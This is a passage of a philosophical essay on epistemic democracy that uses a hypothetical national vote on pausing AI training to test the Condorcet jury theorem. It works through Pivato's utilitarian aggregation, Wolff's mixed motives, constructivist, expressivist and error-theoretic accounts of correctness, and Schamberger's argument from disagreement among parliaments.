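Conflicts of interest can even spoil a vote on something that would be good for everybody. In *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Odora (2024) studies elections in which one option is clearly correct in some circumstances, voters disagree about the better option in others, and nobody knows which circumstances hold. He shows that under some conditions the chance of a correct majority does not approach certainty, however many people vote. Suppose the risk from AI is in fact so high that a pause would be best even for patients waiting for a cure. These patients are 40 percent of voters, and only a fifth of them vote for the pause because they would need very strong evidence to give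 up hope of a cure. If 60 percent of the other voters support the pause, it gets 44 percent of the vote and loses, though it was the correct choice for every voter.

### Counting heads and adding up values

A majority vote gives every voter the same weight, however much she stands to gain or lose. Suppose a pause would be better for 60 voters by one point each on some common scale of welfare, and continued training would be better for the other 40 by three points each. If everybody votes correctly, the pause wins, even though its supporters gain only 60 points in total and its opponents lose 120. Majoritarianism about correctness implies that the vote got the right answer. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to reject that standard, even if the theorem is sound.

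In *Statistical Utilitarianism*, the mathematician Marcus Pivato (2016) instead uses a utilitarian standard, by which the correct option is the one that produces the most total welfare. The 40 voters with more at stake would therefore outweigh the 60. This standard is hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure everyone's welfare on one scale. Voters may misjudge how an option would affect them, and when two people both report a gain of "three", one may stand to gain far more.

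Pivato's answer is that such errors can cancel out in a large population. In the 2013 draft of the chapter, Pivato writes a voter's true welfare from an option as $c_iu_i$, where $u_i$ is her welfare on her own scale and $c_i$ is an unknown factor that converts it to the common one. The person adding up the scores sees neither number. She sees only $u_i$ plus an error $\varepsilon_i$, and simply averages these reports. Pivato assumes that the conversion factors average 1, that the errors average zero, and that both vary independently from voter to voter. The option with the highest average report will then fall short of the best possible average welfare by more than $\delta$ with probability less than *q*, provided that the number of voters *n* satisfies

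$$n\geq\frac{8\,(M^2\sigma_c^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{q\,\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are limits on how widely the conversion factors and the errors vary, and $M$ is a limit on the typical size of people's welfare scores. In Pivato's example, scores lie between −9 and 9, $M$ is 5, $\sigma_c^2$ is 1, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 5. With 600,000 voters, the chosen option is then within 0.2 points of the best one with probability at least 99 percent. Votes involving extinction could require many more voters, because some people may regard it as vastly worse than anything else on the scale. If $M$ were 50 and nothing else changed, the same guarantee would require about 50 million voters.

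Voters on the pause ballot answer only yes or no, without giving scores. Pivato's test for such votes uses each voter's welfare under a pause minus her welfare under continued training. A majority favours the pause if the median (middle) difference is positive, and the pause produces more total welfare if the mean difference is positive. A majority of voters who know their own interests therefore picks the utilitarian option exactly when the median and the mean have the same sign. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, the median is +1 and the mean is −0.6, so the majority picks the pause even though continued training would produce more total welfare.

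How often the two agree is an empirical matter. They must agree if the mean gap between the options is larger than its standard deviation across voters. They also tend to agree in large populations when the gaps follow a bell curve that is not centred on zero. Pivato (2015) proves a similar result for votes among several options in *Condorcet meets Bentham*.

The problem arises when people on one side have systematically more at stake. Pivato's result for voting rules that use rankings explicitly excludes this case, and the pause ballot is probably an example of it, since patients who will die without a new treatment may mostly vote the same way. He also proposes rescaling each voter's scores so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1, which stops people from exaggerating. But with only two options, everyone then gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the method becomes an ordinary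 majority vote. To measure the strength of people's reasons, a ballot would have to offer more options or collect other information about what each group stands to lose.

Pivato's method also requires its own moral assumptions. Welfare must be meaningfully comparable between people, and total welfare must be what matters, however the gains and losses are distributed. He leaves it to political philosophers to decide whether a society should want this kind of utilitarianism, even where it is statistically feasible.

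### Selfish votes and public-spirited votes

In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised a different difficulty, which he called the mixed-motivation problem. If some people vote for what is good for them and others for what they think is good for everyone, the total may reflect neither. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives his numbers, which we can apply to the pause ballot. Suppose that continued training is in the interests of 40 percent of voters, who all vote for it. The other 60 percent vote for the common good, and a fifth of them, like a fifth of the whole population, believe that continued training serves it. Continued training then wins with 52 percent, although only a minority benefits from it and only a minority thinks it is best for society. If the share who believed this were 40 percent instead, it would win with 64 percent, and both groups would still be minorities.

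Wolff's example depends on public-spirited voters making mistakes. If they always recognised the common good, the 60 percent who are public-spirited would all vote the same way and decide the result. Because they can be mistaken, Wolff concluded that nobody can be sure that a democratic vote "reveals either the majority interest or the common good". Estlund had a similar worry about factions, but Wolff's voters need not belong to one.

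One reply is to tell voters whether to vote on self-interest or the common good. In Wolff's example, continued training would lose either way, with 40 percent of the vote if everyone voted on self-interest and 20 percent if everyone voted on the common good. But nobody can check whether voters follow the instruction.

Goldman's account supplies a better reply, because it lets each voter's ends be selfish or altruistic. All voters then answer the same question, which option is better by their own values. For a public-spirited voter, this is the option that is better for society. Suppose that a pause is better for society. It is then correct by the values of the 60 percent who are public-spirited, who have competence 0.8, while continued training is correct by the values of the other 40 percent, who never make a mistake. Wolff's result becomes another case in which a minority judges more accurately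 which option is better by its own values. By Goodin and Spiekermann's condition, the public-spirited voters would need a competence above 0.83 to win, slightly more than their 0.8.

So the total has a clear meaning, even though the vote still goes wrong. Wolff could fairly answer that this is little comfort. It's easier to know what would be good for oneself than what would be good for a whole society, so altruistic voters may regularly lose to selfish ones.

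### What the voter-specific reading assumes about morality

On this reading, a voter can be right or wrong about the pause ballot even if there is no moral fact about how much risk is justifiable. There does have to be a fact about which option her own values favour. Some mistakes about this are easy to understand, such as believing that a pause would last six months when it would last ten years, or that it would stop medical research that in fact uses older systems.

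It is less clear how she could be wrong about the values themselves. She might accept a 2 percent risk of extinction but refuse the same gamble described as a one in fifty chance that everybody she knows will die. If her present opinion settles what her values favour, she cannot be mistaken about the moral part of the ballot, only about the facts. If what she would think after careful reflection settles it, she can be mistaken about both, but we then have to say how much reflection is enough. Different ways of reflecting might also lead her to different answers, in which case neither option would be correct for her. Baurmann and Brennan add that a voter who knew exactly what a candidate would bring about still could not be sure how she would judge it later. This is a serious problem for a vote on a ten-year pause, since some of the healthy 20-year-olds who voted for it would be patients by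 the end.

Facts about which option is correct by a voter's values, like facts about people's interests, do not require moral realism, with one exception. A voter may want above all to do whatever is morally right without having a settled view of what that is. Which option is correct by her values then depends on what is morally right, and so on whether anything is. The same problem arises for a public-spirited voter unless she has a definite idea of the common good, such as saving the most lives or improving the position of the worst-off.

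As with a common good built on people's interests, getting from the vote to "there should be a pause" takes a separate moral premise. Here the premise is that the majority's values should prevail. Horn, in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, observes that epistemic democrats never treat a policy's rightness as strictly determined by what most people, or even all people, prefer. Someone who adopts the premise comes close to doing so. They can still say that a vote was wrong because voters misjudged what their values favour, but they can't criticise the values themselves. If 60 percent of a population would happily allow dangerous AI experiments where an accident could kill only the other 40 percent, the experiments are correct by that premise, and a competent majority will approve them.

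The premise also has to specify whose majority counts. List and Spiekermann point out that the overall truth depends on who belongs to the electorate. A pause could be correct by the values of most people in one country but incorrect by the values of most people in the world.

A realist might think it true that the majority's values should prevail, at least when nobody's basic rights are at risk. An expressivist might be committed to majority rule without thinking that she is describing a fact. An error theorist could use the theorem to predict whose values will win, but would deny that their winning makes the result morally right.

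## Correctness without independent moral facts: constructivism, expressivism and error theory (1977 to 2013)

A pause can be correct by one voter's values and incorrect by another's, but many people who argue about the risks of AI think that anyone who would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction for a slightly higher income is making a moral mistake, whatever her values are. A realist can explain the mistake as a false belief about an independent moral fact. Constructivists, expressivists and error theorists do not believe in such facts, so they must either explain the mistake differently or deny that there is one. Their answer determines whether, on their view, a majority could make the same mistake.

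### When the vote sets the standard

Suppose a constructivist treats the vote itself as the procedure that determines what is morally true. A 501 to 500 vote for a pause would then make pausing right, and if one supporter had switched sides, pausing would have been wrong. The majority is correct by definition. A voter's competence is only her chance of ending up on the winning side, so a jury theorem gives no reason to trust the result.

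Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, describes a subtler version in which a vote can sometimes be wrong. It judges decisions only by whether they are democratic, which requires that they come from a democratic procedure and leave future democratic procedures intact. A fair vote to disenfranchise women or to hand all lawmaking permanently to an AI system would fail the second condition. A vote to continue risky training might fail it too, because extinction would end elections. But the end of elections would be a strange reason to object to extinction, which suggests that the standard leaves out most of what people care about on the pause ballot.

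### When an ideal procedure sets it

Other constructivists appeal to hypothetical procedures. In John Rawls's "original position", people choose principles of justice without knowing their own identity, interests or idea of a good life. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody deciding about the pause would know whether she was the 75-year-old patient or the healthy 20-year-old. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas imagines a discussion among fully informed people who have unlimited time and are persuaded only by good reasons. As with Cohen's standard, real voters could easily reach a different conclusion from the one these procedures would produce, so a majority can be wrong.

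Habermas denies that any standard stands above the political process, but Estlund replies that Habermas's own theory contains one. Habermas counts a decision as legitimate if ideal deliberation could have produced it, regardless of how people actually reached it. This standard is procedure-independent in the sense that a jury theorem requires, even though it refers to an imaginary procedure.

Rawls and Habermas also avoid calling political principles "true". In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund finds neither one's reasons convincing. Rawls was willing to call moral principles true if people arrived at them by construction, and he did not object to mathematicians who understand truths about prime numbers in a similar way. He avoided the word in politics because citizens with different religions and philosophies share no standpoint from which to call a principle true. Habermas thought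 moral validity was only analogous to truth, but he found the analogy so close that he did not much mind which word people used.

For Estlund, a theory leaves room for truth and error if it sets a standard that our actual choices could fail to meet. He compares the standard to a target, which a person can miss or replace with the wrong one. Suppose a voter believes that society should keep the risk of extinction below 1 percent, and wrongly thinks that continued training would do so. If 1 percent is the correct limit, she has the right target but misses it. If the ideal procedure would set the limit at one in a million, she is also aiming at the wrong target.

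The standard of correctness need not be fixed in advance. Fuerstein (2019) explains in *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* that the American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that democracy tracks a fixed truth, and judged a decision's success by whether people were satisfied with it on reflection. A majority could fail this test if people later regretted its decision. The test works fairly well for a ten-year pause, which people could live through and then assess, but it can't be applied after an extinction because nobody would be left to assess the decision.

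An ideal procedure avoids that problem, but its answer depends on how we describe the people in it. If those behind the veil care most about avoiding the worst outcome, as Rawls thought they would, they will probably refuse a 2 percent risk of extinction. If they want the highest average welfare, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, they might accept it if the benefits were large enough.

### Competence at matching an ideal choice

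If the correct choice is the one idealised people would make, a voter's competence is her probability of making that choice. Nobody can observe idealised people, so we need some other reason to think this probability is above one half.

One suggestion is to make real voting more like the ideal procedure, in the hope that similar procedures will produce similar results. Estlund finds versions of this idea in Rawls, Joshua Cohen and others, and argues that it fails. His main target is a comparison with T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which imaginary "contractors" look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On Estlund's reading, each contractor objects only for her own personal reasons, but a single reasonable objection can block a proposal.

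Suppose a country has to choose between a fast and a slow plan for developing AI. The fast plan would put 5 percent of the population in grave danger and leave everyone else no worse off. The slow plan would endanger nobody but would slightly reduce the income of the other 95 percent. The endangered contractors would veto the fast plan. Nobody could reasonably veto the slow plan, because the only alternative is far worse for someone else, so the slow plan is correct. But if real voters consider only their own objections, 95 percent will choose the fast plan. The voters' average competence is then 0.05, although they have considered the same kind of reasons as the contractors.

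Contractors do make allowances for one another, by not vetoing a proposal when every alternative would be at least as bad for somebody else as the proposal is for them. But voters have no veto, so this rule does not tell them which plan to support, and Estlund could find no equivalent rule for voting. Giving every citizen a real veto would not help either. In an electorate of millions, somebody would mistakenly block almost any proposal, so the existing policy would remain.

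The voters would do better to ask directly which plan nobody could reasonably reject. (The contractors can't ask this themselves, because their answer would depend on what a further set of contractors would accept, and so on forever.) The question is hard, and we can't assume that people will usually get it right. Estlund points out that if two parties always vote against each other on yes-or-no questions, their chances of voting correctly must add up to one, so if one party is above a half, the other is below it. He thinks that the biases and factual errors that could put either party below a half could also put the average legislator below it.

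*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) calls the obstacles to applying the jury theorem to democracy "fatal". Estlund still thinks democracies can make better decisions than a coin toss, mainly because people talk to each other. He illustrates this with blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Each has good reason to think it is some other animal, so if they vote on whether it is an elephant, they will get it wrong, and adding more blind men will only make this more certain. If they describe to each other what they are touching, they may work it out.

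So with an idealised standard, voting on morals need not presuppose realism, but Estlund, who has defended such standards at length, does not think they make the theorem useful.

### How an expressivist can call a majority mistaken

Expressivists seem to be in a harder position. If a vote for the pause expresses disapproval of a gamble, it isn't obvious what the vote could be right or wrong about.

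Estlund thinks this worry mixes up two questions. He defines truth in a "minimal" sense, in which a statement that something is unjust is true if and only if the thing is unjust. An expressivist who holds that a 2 percent risk of extinction is unjust can therefore accept that her judgment is minimally true, and can also hold that the risk would still be unjust if most people voted for it. What Estlund calls a political nihilist cannot say this, because she thinks there is no appropriate standard for judging political decisions. Expressivism is a theory about the state of mind of someone who calls a gamble unjust, and it does not imply that no gamble is unjust.

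Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to show how expressivists can earn the right to this kind of talk. In an interview, *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* (Blackburn, 2002), he explains the name by saying that when we moralise, we express attitudes and put pressure on people's plans and conduct, but we talk "as if" there were a truth to be had. Allan Gibbard has a similar project in terms of norms and plans.

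Expressivists explain "this gamble is wrong" as the expression of an attitude. Many then add that "it is true that this gamble is wrong" does little more than repeat the original judgment. The claim that the gamble would be wrong even if everybody approved of it sounds like realism, but quasi-realists interpret it as another moral judgment. When the speaker imagines a world in which everyone, including herself, favours the gamble, she disapproves of the gamble in that world too.

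The sentence "I might be mistaken" is harder to account for. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) explains that the steps so far allow me to say that anyone who disagrees with me is wrong, but do not show how I could be wrong myself. Minimal truth lets an outvoted citizen call the majority mistaken, but she can learn from the majority only if she can take seriously the possibility that the mistake is hers.

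Blackburn's answer starts from qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He thinks other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume he never lacks them himself. On his account, thinking that I might be mistaken means thinking that my opinion might change if I improved in these ways. A voter who would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction might suspect that she has never really imagined extinction, and a neighbour who would refuse it might suspect that he has never really imagined ten more years of cancer deaths.

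### Egan's objection

Andy Egan replied to Blackburn in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He accepts that Blackburn's account covers many ordinary worries about being wrong. But suppose that one of my moral judgments would survive every change I would count as an improvement. I then seem unable, on Blackburn's account, to make sense of the thought that this judgment is mistaken. I can still call your opposite judgment mistaken, even if it is just as stable, because I disagree with it. Egan concludes that quasi-realism implies that "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can", and he calls this unpardonably smug, using Blackburn's own phrase against him.

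Blackburn replied in 2009. According to Gamester, Blackburn means his proposal to explain what people are thinking when they think they might be wrong, not what makes a judgment wrong. Stability then does not guarantee correctness, so it does not follow that I am infallible about my most stable judgments. It is less clear what I would be thinking if I worried that one of them was wrong, since by assumption no improvement would change my mind. Gamester finds the existing replies to Egan inadequate and argues instead that when two reasonable moral outlooks disagree at the most fundamental level, it can be indeterminate which is correct.

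### What competence could mean for an expressivist

Suppose that each of 1,001 independent voters has a 55 percent chance of voting for the pause. Ann favours the pause, so she takes the voters' competence to be 0.55 and concludes that the majority is almost certain to be right. Ben wants training to continue, so he takes their competence to be 0.45 and concludes that the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Neither has learned anything from the theorem, because each had to settle the moral question before judging the voters' reliability.

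Blackburn's proposal suggests a better definition. We could define a voter's competence as the probability that her vote matches the judgment that would survive improvements in information, imagination and the rest. Ann and Ben can both ask about this before deciding who is right. If they agree on what counts as an improvement, and think that better versions of themselves would agree about the pause, other people's votes can be evidence of where they would both end up. Ann then has a reason to reconsider if she loses, even though she believes in no independent moral facts. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for advanced AI, relies on a similar idea of what people would want if they knew more and thought better.)

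This works only to the extent that better information and imagination would lead people to agree. If a fully informed and imaginative Ann would still refuse the gamble, and an equally improved Ben would still take it, there is no shared answer for their votes to track. Each could insist that the other is fundamentally wrong, which returns us to the calculation with 0.55 and 0.45. Or they could accept Gamester's view that it may be indeterminate who is right, in which case there may be no correct option by which to define competence. How often such disagreement would persist on the pause ballot depends on how much of it comes from ignorance and poor imagination.

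### Error theory

The best-known defence of error theory is *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (not the Mackie who answered Riker). One of his reasons for denying that there are moral facts was that deep moral disagreements between societies are easier to explain by their different ways of life than by some societies perceiving moral facts badly. Another was that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because simply knowing about one would give a person a reason to act, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. Expressivists reply, as Gamester explains, that moral judgments are not attempts to represent the world, so they cannot misrepresent it.

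If Mackie was right, voters on both sides of the moral part of the ballot have false beliefs. Condorcet's formula assumes that exactly one option is correct, and here neither is, so it is better to call the voters' competence undefined than zero. With a competence of zero, the formula would make the majority certain to be wrong, which would imply that the opposite answer is correct when it is also false.

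Error theory complicates ballots on which one side only denies what the other asserts. An error theorist thinks that nothing is morally wrong, so on this view "no" is the true answer both to "Is it morally wrong to run this risk?" and to "Is it morally wrong to pause?" Voters could answer both questions correctly without learning anything about what to do.

Even if Mackie was right, voters can still be right or wrong about how likely a catastrophe is, which policy would serve their own interests and which norms prevail in their society. A conventionalist would say that those norms settle what is morally correct there, but an error theorist would not. Voters can also answer conditional questions. "If we want to keep the risk of extinction below 1 percent, do we need a pause?" has a true answer whether or not anyone ought to want that. Mackie thought that people still had to decide which moral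 rules to live by. A vote could be a sensible way to do so, but the majority would be choosing a limit on acceptable risk rather than discovering one.

Estlund raises a difficulty for political nihilists, who go further and deny that there is any standard for judging the result of a vote. People who campaigned for civil rights laws wanted their country to make the right decision, and did not think that a vote would make it right. A political nihilist has to regard this motive, which most of us admire, as confused. Estlund admits that this does not refute the nihilist, and an error theorist could reply that admirable people often hold false beliefs.

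### Landemore's weak cognitivism and Muirhead's reply

A defender of voting could perhaps avoid choosing between these theories by relying only on values that almost everybody accepts, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore does. In her paper *Democratic Reason* (Landemore, 2009), which preceded her 2013 book of the same name, she argues that large, inclusive groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts because their members interpret the world differently. In one of her examples, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, a juror from a poor neighbourhood helps to undermine the case against the defendant because he knows how people really hold a switchblade. Landemore accepts that her argument needs a procedure-independent standard, but she doesn't address what makes a choice right in the paper.

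In the book she defends "political cognitivism", roughly the view that political questions can have better and worse answers. Kiik (2023), in *Knowledge and Democracy*, adopts a weak version based on "basic values", such as preserving human life when other things are equal. He combines it with Estlund's list of "primary bads", which includes famine, war, economic collapse and genocide. A form of government that avoids these more often is better, at least in that respect. Kiik regards doubts about this as what Charles Sanders Peirce called "paper doubts", which a person can write down but does not really have.

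Weak cognitivism is clearest in extreme cases, where hardly anyone would need a vote. It implies that voting to accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in return for slightly cheaper software would be wrong. It is much less useful in the 2 percent case, because a pause would also lead to deaths if it delayed cures. Preserving human life therefore counts on both sides, and other things are not equal.

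The jurors in Landemore's example also agree about what they are trying to find out, so a new fact about switchblades can move them all in the same direction. Voters on the pause ballot may not have this advantage. If somebody suggests a five-year pause with exemptions for medical research, one voter may think it better than a full pause while another thinks it worse, even if they agree about all its effects. Discussion could then end before the group finds the best policy, if there is one.

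In 2014 Russell Muirhead, another political theorist, objected that the main case for democracy is the legitimacy of its procedures, not its ability to get things right. Much of politics, he argued, is about what counts as a problem, and no single definition is correct. On controversial moral questions, a democracy can often do no better than balance competing claims, which leaves many citizens dissatisfied. The pause ballot treats safety as the problem. Others might think the real problem is that a few companies control the technology, or that new medicines arrive too slowly, and a vote on the pause could not show who was right.

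*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes*, a reply to Muirhead, argues that purely procedural theories of legitimacy fail, so if democracy is legitimate, that must be partly because of its potential to make good decisions. That seems right about the choice between a pause and a disaster. But the argument leaves much of Muirhead's objection unanswered, because a majority can reliably answer the question it is given even if somebody else chose the wrong question.

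### What philosophers and voters believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about these theories in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which had 1,785 respondents. About 62 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26 percent toward anti-realism. On a separate question, 69 percent favored cognitivism and 21 percent non-cognitivism. When asked a more detailed question, 21 percent favored constructivism, 11 percent expressivism and 5 percent error theory. Most of the remaining support went to two forms of realism. The survey did not define realism, so a constructivist could reasonably have chosen either answer to the first question.

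Condorcet's theorem is hard to apply to the philosophers themselves, even though realism is presumably true or false whatever they think, because they share many influences and nobody knows their competence. Realism won by around 600 votes. If the philosophers were independent, the odds in favour of realism would be more than ten billion to one with a competence of 0.51, and the odds against it would be just as long with a competence of 0.49.

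Ordinary voters' beliefs about morality also matter, because the theorem requires votes that report judgments about a common question, and a person who thinks that moral questions have no correct answers might use her ballot to state a preference instead. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave participants statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each one was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Participants treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about conventions or taste, and nearly as objective as statements of fact. But their answers varied widely between issues, and they were much more likely to see a correct answer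 about robbing a bank than about abortion or euthanasia.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright suspected that earlier studies had not given people a clear enough choice between the theories. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they explained the options more fully and checked that participants had understood them. Most answers favoured some form of anti-realism, although few people held one theory consistently across all the tasks.

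These results do not show that voters merely state preferences. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts can still vote for what she thinks people would accept under fair conditions, or for what she thinks she would support if she were better informed. On a constructivist or expressivist account, that vote could be right or wrong. But Goodwin and Darley found the least belief in correct answers on the most contested issues, and the acceptable risk of extinction is contested. Some voters may therefore be judging what should happen while others report what they would like, and the total would combine answers to two different questions. A pollster could check this by adapting Goodwin and Darley's test, asking each voter whether someone who knew the same facts but voted the other way must be mistaken.

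## Three standards of correctness and the dilemma they face (2018 to 2025)

If voters are answering different questions, a defender of majority voting has to say which question the result settles. In *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann suggested that several answers would be acceptable. Their book applies jury theorems to real politics, and most of it concerns ordinary facts of the kind that scientists study. But governments also have to decide what is worth doing, so the book describes three standards by which a decision about values could be correct: moral realism, conventionalism and majoritarianism about correctness. Goodin and Spiekermann don't commit themselves to any of the three, but they are inclined to think that any of them, or any combination, would make the theorems relevant to politics.

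### What each standard means for the pause ballot

For a realist, the correct answer depends on whether the benefits of continued training really can justify a 2 percent risk of extinction. For a conventionalist, it depends on the community's moral norms, meaning what people there generally endorse on reflection. These norms may be unclear. Most countries require the maker of a new medicine to show that it is safe before selling it, but few require this of new software, so whether the norms favour a pause may depend on whether people think AI is more like medicine or software. For a majoritarian, the correct answer is the one supported by the values of the larger part of the community, within limits that prevent majority tyranny.

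A jury theorem requires a standard that a vote can fail to meet, and each of these standards qualifies. Goodin and Spiekermann also make the voters' task easier by counting a decision as correct if it picks the better of the options on offer. Voters on the pause ballot therefore only have to judge whether a pause is better than no pause, without working out the ideal policy on AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, by Spiekermann and Franz Dietrich, goes further and accepts any standard that is independent of the voting process, including prior deliberation. A constructivist could therefore use a norm that people constructed before the decision. Siscoe (2024), in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*, mentions satisfying voters' collective preferences and avoiding major harms as two further standards that a defender of democracy could use.

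The condition that the norm must come first is harder to meet for AI than it looks. Suppose a country has no settled view on whether AI is more like medicine or more like software, and the campaign before the ballot persuades most people that it is more like medicine. The campaign has then created the norm by which a conventionalist would judge the vote, so the standard depends on the deliberation. An older, more general norm, such as one against endangering people without their consent, would avoid this problem but would not settle which dangers are small enough to ignore.

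We also have to specify which standard applies. Suppose that a pause is morally right in the realist's sense, that the values of 60 percent of voters favour continued training while those of the other 40 percent favour the pause, and that each voter has a 0.8 chance of voting for the option her values favour. The pause then gets 44 percent of the vote on average. In a large electorate it will almost certainly lose, and the majority will be right by the majoritarian standard but wrong by the realist one. The theorem may be relevant under either standard, but anyone who reports that the majority was "probably right" has to say which standard they mean.

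### Schamberger's argument from disagreement

The philosopher Christoph Schamberger (2023) argues in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that none of the three standards meets the theorem's requirements. He considers only defences of democracy that rest on jury theorems, and he concentrates on votes in parliaments, although he thinks similar points apply to ordinary voters.

He begins with realism. Goodin and Spiekermann find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than random, since even a coin toss is right half the time. Schamberger replies, following Estlund, that a prejudice such as racism or sexism could easily push voters below one half on the questions it affects. But he does not try to measure voters' competence directly. He looks instead at what democracies decide:

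1. If moral realism is true, moral facts do not keep changing, and they do not differ from one country to the next.
2. If the theorem's conditions hold, a parliament with several hundred members is almost certain to decide in line with those facts.
3. Democratic parliaments should therefore nearly always agree on moral questions.
4. In fact they often make opposite decisions, for instance about euthanasia and drugs, and majorities often change their minds.
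5. So if realism is true, the theorem's conditions do not hold. Either representatives are not competent, or some other condition fails.

Schamberger claims only that we cannot both be realists and use the theorem to show that democracies are reliable, not that realism is false. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examined several attempts to refute realism by appealing to moral disagreement, and concluded that some clearly fail and that realists may well be able to meet the challenge the others pose. Schamberger's reasoning would also apply to a constructivist who thinks that an ideal procedure has one outcome for everybody, because she too should expect competent parliaments to agree.

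Schamberger considers five objections. The first is that defenders of democracy need only claim that it does better than other systems, and that dictatorships and theocracies disagree with one another even more than democracies do. He accepts that democracies agree more, but replies that they still agree much less than the theorem implies. His reply seems too quick. Democracies could be right more often than dictatorships without being nearly always right, so the defenders' claim does not imply that democracies will nearly always agree.

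Another objection is that democracies are young and may converge as they mature, since they have already abolished slavery and introduced freedom of religion and speech. He answers that economic and social policy shows no such trend, but swings back and forth as governments change. Convergence would not show that democracies were right, either. Many Western states have recently moved toward tighter limits on immigration and asylum, and he doubts that these decisions are correct. But this example relies on his own view of which policies are right, which he presumes most political philosophers share.

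The objection he takes most seriously is that the right policy may depend on a country's circumstances, even if the basic moral facts are the same everywhere. Raising public spending might be right for a rich country with a stagnant economy and wrong for one that is deeply in debt. He replies with a thought experiment in which the members of the British Parliament and the United States Congress exchange seats for some years. They already know their new country well and settle there permanently with their families, so they have to live with the results. He expects the British legislators would raise American spending on health and welfare, cut the military budget and shorten prison sentences. If so, the present differences in policy come largely from the legislators rather than from the countries' circumstances.

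Circumstances matter a good deal for the factual part of the pause ballot. A country that hosts several leading AI companies could slow the technology by pausing, while a country that hosts none would achieve very little, so their parliaments could vote in opposite ways and both be right. Circumstances matter less for the moral part, because extinction would kill people in every country. It is hard to see why a 2 percent risk of it would be acceptable in Canada and unacceptable in Japan, though a poorer country might benefit more from AI.

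A related objection is that people's acceptance of a law is itself a moral reason to adopt it. Schamberger allows that this could justify small differences between countries, but thinks wide acceptance cannot make an unjust law correct. A final objection is that politicians vote to win re-election. He agrees that many do, but then they are not voting on the moral facts, which gives the realist a further reason to doubt that their votes track those facts.

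### How much disagreement a jury theorem allows

The second step of the argument requires parliaments to be almost certainly right, which follows from Condorcet's theorem only if the members' competence is comfortably above one half. Parliaments can fail to converge even when Condorcet's conditions hold exactly. In a parliament of 601 independent members with competence 0.505, the majority is right only about 60 percent of the time, and two such parliaments would disagree on nearly half of all questions.

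Dietrich and Spiekermann had already given up the conclusion that large groups are almost infallible. Their 2012 paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, replaced the usual competence assumption with a weaker one. They define a "problem" as the question together with every influence the voters share, such as common evidence, common theories or even the weather. A voter's competence varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on easy problems and below one half on difficult ones, where the shared influences are misleading. Voters have a "tendency to competence" if, for any amount, their competence is at least as likely to be that far above one half as that far below it. For instance, competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as competence of 0.3.

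Tendency to competence requires more than voters being right most of the time. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. A randomly chosen voter is right 74 percent of the time, but a huge electorate is right only 50 percent of the time, because its majority gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong. The condition rules this case out, because competence of 0.49 is common here and 0.51 never occurs.

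If voters have this tendency, and are independent once we hold the problem fixed, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. But as groups grow, their reliability approaches a limit, which is the share of problems that are easy plus half the share on which competence is exactly one half. If 80 percent of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the limit is 80 percent. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrative distributions, a single voter is right 57 percent of the time and a huge group 65 percent.

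A reliability of 0.8 is fairly good but leaves plenty of room for disagreement. If ten parliaments were each independently right with probability 0.8, all ten would agree on a given question only about 11 percent of the time. The most likely result would be a split of eight to two.

| Each parliament is right with probability | All ten agree | Any two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 68% |
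| 0.5 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 68% |

So a realist can accept the disagreement Schamberger describes and still hold that democracies are usually right. His thought experiment is consistent with this view. If British legislators would bring British policies to Washington, they have presumably absorbed influences that their American colleagues have not, and those influences may help in one country and mislead in the other.

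Part of the argument still holds, because on a question with one right answer, the number of parliaments that got it right cannot exceed the number on the larger side. If twenty parliaments voted on the moral part of the pause ballot and split twelve to eight, at most 60 percent of them were right, and perhaps only 40 percent. If parliaments split this way on most moral questions, they are not right 80 percent of the time, let alone 99 percent. We can't easily say how often they split this way, because we tend to notice the questions on which countries differ. No parliament now debates whether to bring back slavery, so the questions that come to a vote are probably the ones democracies find difficult.

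In the bottom row of the table, parliaments that are right 20 percent of the time agree exactly as often as parliaments that are right 80 percent of the time. The rate of agreement therefore also can't show whether voters do better or worse than random. This matters for AI because some influences on voters are worldwide. If every country's voters had read the same misleading arguments about which risks are acceptable, their parliaments might all vote the same way and be wrong.

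The argument does refute the claim that real democracies meet Condorcet's conditions so comfortably that they are almost always right about universal moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also rejects near-infallibility, and suggests that theorems with that conclusion might count as arguments against their own premises. Its reason applies even to pure logic, since mathematicians who vote on a conjecture can all have everything they need to reach the right answer and still fail to see it. A realist could say the same about voters and the acceptable risk of extinction. She would still need a reason to believe moral questions are more often easy than difficult, and the weaker theorem does not supply one.

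### Representatives who answer other questions

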